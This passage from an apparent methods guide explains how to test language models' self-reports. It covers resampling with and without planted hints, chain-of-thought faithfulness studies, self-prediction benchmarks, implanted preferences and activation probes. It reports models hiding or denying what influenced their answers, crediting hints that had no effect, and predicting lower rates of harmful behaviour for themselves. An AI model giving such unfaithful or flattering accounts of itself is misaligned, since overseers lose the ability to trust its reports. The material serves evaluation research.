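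The record also can't show that an item in it affected the model's behavior. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents failed to report a planted defect 16.8% of the time even when every line needed to identify it had entered their context. Testing whether an item had an effect requires editing the prompt, as with the colleague's note.

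## Editing the input to test what the model says influenced it

To test whether the colleague's note influenced the answer, an evaluator runs the prompt many times with the note and the same number of times without it, then compares how often each answer comes up. The evaluator needs the full input and the same model version and settings for both sets of runs, but doesn't need the model's weights.

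### The colleague's note, with numbers

Suppose the model answers B in 21 of 30 samples with the note and in 9 of 30 without it. The note then raises the rate of B answers from 30% to 70%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Another 60 samples would give somewhat different counts, and a standard approximation for the 95% interval is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of samples. This gives 0.40 ± 0.23, or roughly 17 to 63 points. The interval excludes zero, so "it did not affect me" is false as a description of the model's tendency, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

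The result doesn't prove that the note caused the answer the user saw, because the model sometimes answers B without it. If the note never turned the model away from B, about 9 of the 21 B answers would have occurred without it and about 12 depended on it. If the note sometimes did turn the model away from B, more than 12 depended on it. Either way, the evaluator can't tell from the counts which answers those were, so they should score the denial as a claim about rates.

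A model's denial that something influenced it is harder to confirm than to refute. With 30 samples per prompt and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two prompts is about 25 percentage points in each direction, so even identical counts would not rule out a substantial effect. With 500 samples per prompt, the margin is about 6 points. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), which measured how often reasoning models follow one-sentence hints, used 500 samples per question and condition for two models and 200 for a third. An evaluator who wants to support a denial should decide in advance how small an effect counts as none, then collect enough samples to rule out anything larger.

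### Planted hints

In most research on this kind of self-report, the researchers plant the cause themselves. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. The explanation is usually the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an authority figure's supposed answer, and found that these features influenced models whose chains of thought never mentioned them.

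Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern in the answer options
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- information about what the automatic grader expected
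- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

According to Young, the main result was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

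The scoring rule also made a large difference within Young's data. For hints that cited a professor, one method counted acknowledgments in 97.3% of cases and another in 53.9%. The first automatically counted wording such as "the professor believes", while the second used a model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also ran each prompt only once and did not test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, so some answers might have switched after any change of wording.

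Users often see only the final answer, where disclosure is rarer. A rough keyword search by Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested final answers from eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5. A user suggested an answer, and the model had to end its response with a line naming any information it had relied on. The researchers then sampled four answers without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it and at most one of the four answers matched it. They counted it as non-influential if three or four matched, and left the case out if two matched.

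A label based on four samples is noisy. In the example of the colleague's note, the model answers B 30% of the time without the note. If it answered B with the note, this rule would label the note influential about 65% of the time and non-influential about 8% of the time, and would leave the case out the rest of the time. Such errors matter less when averaging over many questions than when judging one answer.

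Nine of the eleven models credited only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had not been influential. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues combined the two kinds of error into *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions the model credited and the share of non-influential ones it didn't. Chance is 0.50, and no model scored above 0.66. Studies that include only cases where the hint changed the answer can't detect false credit, so a model that credited every hint would get a perfect score.

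Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve these reports by training. When they trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answers. Training on the closing line worked much better, raising Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. They derived the correct closing lines from the model's answers with and without the suggestion. Shuffling those lines between examples removed the benefit, so the model had learned more than the format. However, training on user suggestions alone made the model's reports about other kinds of information less accurate.

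Models may disclose the influence of hints in a user's message more readily than the influence of information they encounter while working as agents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views. The information appeared in the user's message or in a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to state a decision to tailor it if the information came from a tool or in raw form. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These rates are less direct evidence of hidden influence than Zhou and colleagues' results, because some answers may have matched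 the preference by chance. The study required only that the model's answer without the information took no firm side.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence. The first point is reasonable because any explanation leaves things out, but it doesn't apply when the model denies the influence or when the instructions require it to list everything it relied on. Nisbett and Wilson tested for both omission and denial by first asking shoppers for their reasons and then asking directly about position. Evaluators can do the same, and should score omissions and denials separately.

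### Comparing stated and measured influence

A hint study checks a single suspected cause, but an explanation usually mentions several. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tests the influence of all the main facts in a question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the woman, now the older candidate, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

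To apply this to many questions, a second model lists the facts in each question, then writes versions that remove or change one fact at a time. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and compute two numbers for every fact. The first is its *causal effect*, measured as the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the answers to the edited and original questions. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. For the colleague's note, counting only B and not-B, it would be

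0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.34

The second number is the share of explanations that imply the fact mattered. The *faithfulness score* is the correlation between the two numbers across the facts in a question, so it is high when the explanations mention influential facts more often than unimportant ones. Because 50 responses still give noisy estimates, the researchers fit a statistical model that pools information from similar facts in different questions.

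One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The rich man checked the oven, the low-income man asked for help with measurements, and GPT-4o had to say which of them was "generally incompetent". It nearly always answered that this could not be determined. All its explanations cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and none cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was ambiguous, as GPT-4o had said, but the mentions of wealth also contributed to its refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this pattern to safety training.

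On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the average faithfulness score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking of these older models means little. Because the score is a correlation, it doesn't change if every explanation overstates every influence by the same amount, so a model could score well while greatly overstating the influence of unimportant facts. The individual comparisons, such as 0.64 against zero for wealth, are more informative than the average.

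### Finding causes that nobody planted

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which part of a prompt produced a strange answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for causes with a pipeline called CHIVE. Karvonen worked on it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The pipeline samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it in a single response. The question then stays fixed, so the investigator can't change what counts as the behaviour after seeing some results.

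The investigator next edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the pipeline collects new responses, and another model answers the fixed question about each one. The investigator then writes an explanation, and a judge model scores how well the experiments support it.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error occurred in 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as the upper limit.

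Karvonen and colleagues use the measured outcomes as labels rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations probably contain mistakes or miss a cause. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They discard edits in between, so the colleague's note, with its 40-point effect, would not have received a label. A poor investigator might choose uninteresting edits, but the measurements would still be valid. A full investigation cost one to two dollars for the investigating and judging models, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

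The pipeline also found misleading explanations without planting anything. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, it called the show a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. This result closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment.

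### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured outcomes as training data. They showed a model its own transcript and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict, with a yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour by at least 30 points. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000.

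They then tested the models on planted hints, which had not appeared in training. Some hints were users' opinions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Others were suggested answers to exam questions, with cues taken from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by Hase and Potts. Each model saw a response that agreed with the hint and had to say whether removing the hint would have changed the answer. Removing it would have changed the answer in half the cases, so a model that only checked for agreement would have scored at chance.

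The table shows how often each model answered "yes". A perfect model would reach 100% in the columns where the hint mattered and 0% in the others. As an outside comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions.

| Who answered | Disputes: hint mattered | Disputes: hint didn't matter | Exams: hint mattered | Exams: hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
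| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered "yes" and the large one "no". Training improved both, but the large model still missed most of the hints that mattered. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its AUROC suggests that it could distinguish the cases better than its yes-or-no answers indicate. The exam results may overstate every model's performance, because the hints that didn't matter pointed to the correct answer more often than those that did, and a model that could work out the correct answer could use this pattern as a clue.

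The result is still notable because the training data contained no planted hints, and earlier training of this kind had transferred poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts, whose method gained 35 points on hint questions but only 2 in a more general test. However, the trained models did not clearly outperform Opus, so the improvement doesn't require knowledge that an outside observer lacks. Tools that read the models' activations didn't help outside observers make these predictions either.

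Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer, the large model got better at crediting the hint only when it had mattered, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. The small model didn't improve. The researchers also gave separate models explanations of other behaviours and had them predict the effects of edits. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

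### Where edits can mislead

An edit often changes more than the evaluator intended. Deleting the colleague's note removes the answer it named, but it also removes the mention of a colleague and shortens the prompt. Comparing several edits can help separate the effects of these changes. The evaluator might replace the note with one that names no answer, then with one that names C. If the rate of B drops to about 30% both times, and the rate of C rises with the second note, the named answer probably influenced the model.

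Swapping the named answer can change more than one thing at once. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to explain an answer that matched an expert's opinion, then changed the opinion but kept the answer the same. This changed both what the expert recommended and whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the experiment couldn't show which change affected the explanation. To reduce such problems, Karvonen and colleagues had a model flag edits that changed several things, and removed about 10% of the remaining claims.

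Causes can also substitute for each other. Suppose the prompt contains both the colleague's note and a web page that recommends B. The model answers B 90% of the time with both, 88% with either one alone and 30% with neither. Deleting only one of them would suggest that it had almost no influence. The evaluator has to delete both to discover that together they raise the rate by 60 points. Zhou and colleagues deliberately count information as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, so their labels measure whether the answer depended on the information, not whether the model used it.

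Gemma's error with randomNum shows the opposite pattern. The error rate was 87% with the names "max" and "min", 17% when only "max" was renamed, 7% when only "min" was, and 3% when both were. The error was common only when both names were present. Renaming "max" alone lowered the rate by 70 points, and renaming "min" alone lowered it by 80. Together these drops exceed the original error rate, so the error can't be divided into a share caused by each name.

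A hint can also make a model less likely to give the answer the hint suggests. The instructions in Hase and Potts's study include a category for hints that "backfired" like this. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, such hints are classed as non-influential because the final answer doesn't match them. That rule suits a test of whether a model credits its sources, but if the model says the hint did not affect it, that statement is false. To check a denial, an evaluator should compare how often the model gives each possible answer with and without the hint.

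The wording of the question also matters. If the evaluator asks "Would you answer B less often without the note?", the model's reply is a prediction that the evaluator can test by resampling. Resampling can't settle "Did the note influence this answer?", because that question is about a single event. "Could the note have influenced your answer?" is nearly useless, because almost anything in a prompt could have some influence and "yes" is a safe reply. The evaluator should also ask about an answer the model actually gave. In the experiment from *What Would Falsify It?*, models sometimes had to justify an answer they had not chosen, which reveals little about how they explain their own choices.

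The wording of a question can change a model's self-report, even when the report can be tested. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that read both images and text what they would answer if one of the two were missing. The original prompt told them to expect the same answer if the missing input would have added nothing. On a dataset about films, removing this remark raised the median predicted rate of changed answers from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across four alternative wordings, the answers still changed more often than the models predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons.

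## Comparing self-predictions with behaviour and with an outside observer

An evaluator can ask a model to predict its response to any situation, not only to an edited prompt. For example, the evaluator might ask whether the model would refuse a particular request, or abandon a correct answer if the user objected. To check such a *self-prediction*, the evaluator presents the actual situation in a separate conversation and compares the model's response with its prediction. An outside observer, usually a second model, then predicts the same responses. Without the observer, the evaluator can't rule out that the model scored well only because its behaviour is easy to predict.

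A self-prediction question should be about a property of the model's response, such as whether it would contain a refusal. If the model has to state the response instead, it can ignore the hypothetical wording and simply respond. The model should also answer without writing out any reasoning. Otherwise it can draft the response and check the draft for the property, which any other reader could do too.

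### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 500 dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a bold one, and the model chooses the cautious option in 300. The model correctly predicts its own choice in 350 cases (70%). The observer, a different model that has read a sample of the first model's earlier choices, predicts correctly in 340 (68%). Always guessing "cautious" would be correct in 300 (60%).

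Privileged access might explain only two percentage points of the model's 70% accuracy in predicting its own behaviour. Anyone who knows the model's most common choice can reach 60% by always guessing it, and the outside observer reaches 68%.

Even those two points may be luck. Because the model and the observer predicted the same cases, the comparison depends on the cases where only one of them was right. Suppose only the model was right in b = 60 cases and only the observer in c = 50. With n = 500 cases, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

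(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This gives 2 ± 4 percentage points, so the observer may still be the better predictor. If the pattern stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 2,100 cases for the interval to exclude zero.

If the model and the observer predict the model's behaviour equally well, the model may still have information about itself that the observer lacks, because the two may be right about different cases. The evaluator can test for this by checking whether both predictions together forecast the behaviour better than the observer's alone. The result also depends on the observer's information. An observer model that has never seen the model's behaviour is easy to beat, one trained on thousands of examples is harder, and a near-copy of the model is harder still.

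### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used an observer trained on examples of the target model's behaviour. They asked models about short hypothetical responses. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response. They also asked whether the next number the model gave in a series would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

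At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means they trained them further, on 30,000 examples of correct self-predictions. On six datasets left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The observer was a second model fine-tuned on the same number and mix of examples about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage wasn't due to one model being the better predictor overall. A shortage of examples didn't explain it either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.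 GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

The trained models had also learned something about their own probabilities. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, yet training cut Llama's average error in a test of this kind from 23.0 to 8.7. After the same amount of training, Llama's predictions about GPT-4o still had an average error of 21.3. The improvement was smaller for some other properties of Llama's answers.

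Another experiment tested whether the model's self-predictions would change when its behaviour did. The researchers took the self-trained GPT-4o and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data included no questions about the model's own behaviour, but it changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. On prompts where its response had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier self, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. The result is some evidence of grounding, although most of the predictions were still wrong.

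Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate their own responses. For example, some layers would compute "Fuji", and later layers would pick out its second letter. The researchers did not test this mechanism, but it would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review before producing its first word. According to Singh and colleagues, simulation would meet the requirement for privileged access but not their further requirement that a model represent its own representations.

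Simulation also limits the practical value of the result. An evaluator who wants a model's one-word response can run the prompt. Self-prediction would save more work on a long agent task, but simulation is least likely to succeed there. The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether the model would give way to a user's hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5%.

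### Near-twins as observers

Song, Mahowald and Hu, three of the researchers behind the temperature experiment described earlier, objected to Binder's result because GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and design, so each might be bad at imitating the other even if neither can introspect. A fair observer should therefore be as similar as possible to the model it is predicting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers they started training from.

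Their reference point was the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. For two sentences that differ by one word, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they computed

preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the model's probability for the whole sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow a near-twin's.

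The researchers found no such advantage. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of its near-twins and close relatives about as well as its own. They matched the probabilities of unrelated models significantly worse, but only by about 0.03.

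In a second experiment, the models judged which of two words better continued a passage. Some passages were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no correct answer, so differences between models could appear more easily. Again, the models had no advantage on their own probabilities.

The experiments have a weakness as tests of self-report, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model could answer it using text about grammar in its training data. The results show that such answers aren't direct readings of the model's sentence probabilities, which matters to linguists who use them as such. The results are weaker evidence about what a model could report if asked about the probabilities themselves. The models also had no training in the task, whereas Binder's models needed training before they showed an advantage. Song and colleagues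 accept that a different setting might produce a positive result.

### The dispute over temperature

The temperature experiment began as a response to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which compares two self-reports by Google's Gemini models. In one, a model that had written a poem about elephants described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done that, and Comșa and Shanahan dismiss the report as an imitation of human writers.

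The other self-report was about the model's temperature setting. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 directly, it usually denied having one. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. They presented the exchanges as illustrations and did not measure how often the answers were right.

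Song and colleagues also compared the models with outside observers, using sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The model that wrote a sentence judged its own temperature, then judged the same sentence in a separate prompt that said only that a language model had written it. Other models judged the sentence too. No model did better than chance, and the model that wrote the sentence did no better than the others.

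These reports therefore fail the test of accuracy, which even Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition requires. However, Song and colleagues tested newer models because Gemini Pro 1.0 was no longer available. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 because its writing varied more with temperature than that of Gemini Pro 1.5. This may have made the temperature easier for the model to judge, but it would have made it easier for an outside reader too.

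Comșa and Shanahan also point out that any model can continue another model's conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Evaluators can therefore easily use a second model as an observer by pasting in the transcript and asking the same first-person question. If the second model answers as accurately as the first, the transcript probably contained everything needed for the answer.

### Implanting the property to be reported

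Temperature is convenient as a reference point because the experimenter sets it, but it has little to do with how a model makes decisions. Fine-tuning lets researchers implant a preference or habit and then ask the model to describe it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each decision-maker gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They chose the option with the higher total of

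weight × value

across the attributes. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and the two flats are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, and flat B scores 0.5 and 0.1. Flat A's total is 72 − 32 = 40 and flat B's is 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth chooses flat A.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used a statistical model to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the fine-tuning had worked, though not perfectly. In separate conversations, the models had to imagine being a decision-maker, such as Macbeth, and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work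 out the weights from them.

The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested whether this training improved reports about 100 new decision-makers for which the models had no implanted weights. For these, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what each character would want. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used.

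| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

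The original model serves as an outside observer that has general knowledge but hasn't seen the choices. Its scores are near zero, so common sense can't be the main source of the reports on implanted weights. The final scores are close to the best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights, a correlation of about 0.80.

The experiment doesn't show privileged access, because it had no observer that knew the model's choices. Someone who saw enough of them could estimate the weights, as the researchers did. Common-sense guessing is also harder to rule out for the existing weights, since another model might guess what Jean Valjean would want from a breakfast cereal about as well as GPT-4o reports it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be introspecting at all. Learning to choose as Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's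 preferences, in which case their reports come from stored knowledge rather than from inspecting a decision in progress.

The method builds on Betley and colleagues' *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), which implanted broader dispositions. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse, and the models could then report the tendency with no examples of it in the conversation. Other models, trained to write insecure code, described their code as insecure. The grammar study by Song and colleagues suggests another explanation for the second result. The original training text may already have linked insecure code with people admitting to writing it, so fine-tuning on the code could have made the admission more likely too. This problem is less likely with random weights, because no existing text links Macbeth with a dislike of large flats.

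An evaluator who implants a property has to confirm that the model's behaviour changed, and should ask the original model the same questions. Where possible, they should also implant the opposite property in another copy. If a risk-seeking copy and a risk-averse copy both call themselves bold, their self-reports aren't tracking the disposition.

### Tests from 2026

Binder's models needed training to predict themselves, and Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without it. Their benchmark has four tasks:

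- predict which word would appear at a given position in the model's response, up to the tenth
- predict what the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its responses
- write clues from which a fresh copy of the model could guess a secret word

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would be expected about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). This is fairly weak evidence, and the observers were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the target's behaviour. The comparison also didn't adjust for how similar the models were. In the clue task, every model in the main table scored above 90%, which leaves little room for differences.

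The researchers also found that GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was closer to its actual choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. They take this as proof that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But they didn't compare the model's predictions with an outside observer's, so the result doesn't show that the access is privileged. The request for a prediction may have prompted a more careful answer.

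*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reported a positive result. It measured how much an explanation of a model's answer helped other models predict that model's behaviour. Explanations by the model itself helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some models might have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage. Part of the difference could still arise because a model is more similar to itself than to the outside explainers, which came from other families.

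*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their general tendencies instead of single responses. It tested 12 models on nine evaluations covering behaviours such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. The model had to predict these rates, and its score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates across subjects. The table shows the average correlations over all models and evaluations with usable data.

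| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its record on other cases | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
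| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The model did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. The 0.35 for other models' predictions may be partly due to averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A more direct comparison scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, and this advantage was not clearly greater for larger models. The models seem to apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave to themselves, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects applied shared theories about people.

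Asking models about themselves did clearly affect their predictions of harmful behaviour. Given a description of the situation, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to a model's assurance that it would not do something harmful.

The study didn't rule out self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' measured behaviour, self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a small correlation of 0.12 with the target's behaviour. This might reflect self-knowledge or just a good reading of the questions. Some evaluations also had little model-specific behaviour to predict. For exam accuracy, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. The share reached 97% for one group of agent tasks, but the models saw only the opening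 of a long interaction, which makes prediction difficult for any predictor.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the fine-tuning changed that behaviour, so a prediction could match how the model behaved before fine-tuning but not after. Training a model in self-report therefore requires measuring its behaviour again afterwards.

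### Why the results can all hold

These studies asked models for different kinds of information. A model can compute a one-word response in a single pass through its layers, so it may be able to answer a question about that response by simulating the response first. It can't compute in a single pass how often it would give way to users across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why training can teach a model to report a property of one response, but can only add stored facts about its general tendencies. Plunkett's models may have acquired such facts while learning the choices. A model without these facts has to rely on what it knows about AI assistants, which an outside observer also knows.

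The observers also had different advantages. Binder's had been trained on the target's behaviour, Naphade's had not, and some in the grammar study were nearly identical to the target. A model could easily predict itself better than the first two kinds of observer could, but only as well as a nearly identical model could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly proposes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

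Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access depends on what the observer is allowed to do. Binder's observer could study examples of the target's behaviour but couldn't run the target on the test prompt. An observer who could run it would get the response directly, using about as much computation as asking the target for a prediction. The temperature paper defines privileged access by comparing a self-report with any outside method that uses the same amount of computation, so under that definition the target would have no advantage over this observer. The paper nevertheless cites Binder's result as evidence of privileged access.

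Repeating Binder et al.'s experiment with two very similar models would help show whether a model predicts itself better because it has access to information about itself or because other models are too different from it. Researchers could train two models with the same architecture from different random starting weights, then fine-tune both to predict the first model's responses. If the first model still predicted those responses better than the second, differences between the models would be a much less plausible explanation.

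## Comparing the report with measurements of the model's activations

Suppose a model rates its interest in a conversation at 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. An evaluator can't confirm that number from the log, and it isn't obvious what behaviour would confirm it. But if some pattern in the model's activations correlates with interest, the evaluator can measure the pattern and see whether the model gives higher ratings when the pattern is stronger. This requires access to the activations, so only the developer can do it for a closed model. For an open-weight model, the computing requirements can be modest. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured eight models on two workstations, using about 225 hours of GPU time in total.

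### How to build a probe

Researchers often build a probe from contrasting examples. For wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under two system prompts. One told the model that it was profoundly sad and the other that it was profoundly happy. Both asked for accurate content, so the two sets of answers should differ mainly in tone. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each set and took the difference:

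direction = average(happy) − average(sad)

Researchers score a new piece of text by multiplying each number in its activations by the matching number in the direction, then adding up the products. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the happy answers average (3, 1) and the sad ones (1, 2), the direction is the difference, (2, −1). A response with activations (2.5, 1) then scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, and one with (1, 1.5) scores 0.5, so the first lies further towards the happy answers. The score has no natural unit, so researchers usually express differences in standard deviations (SD). Martorell and Bianchi's formula also corrects for variance.

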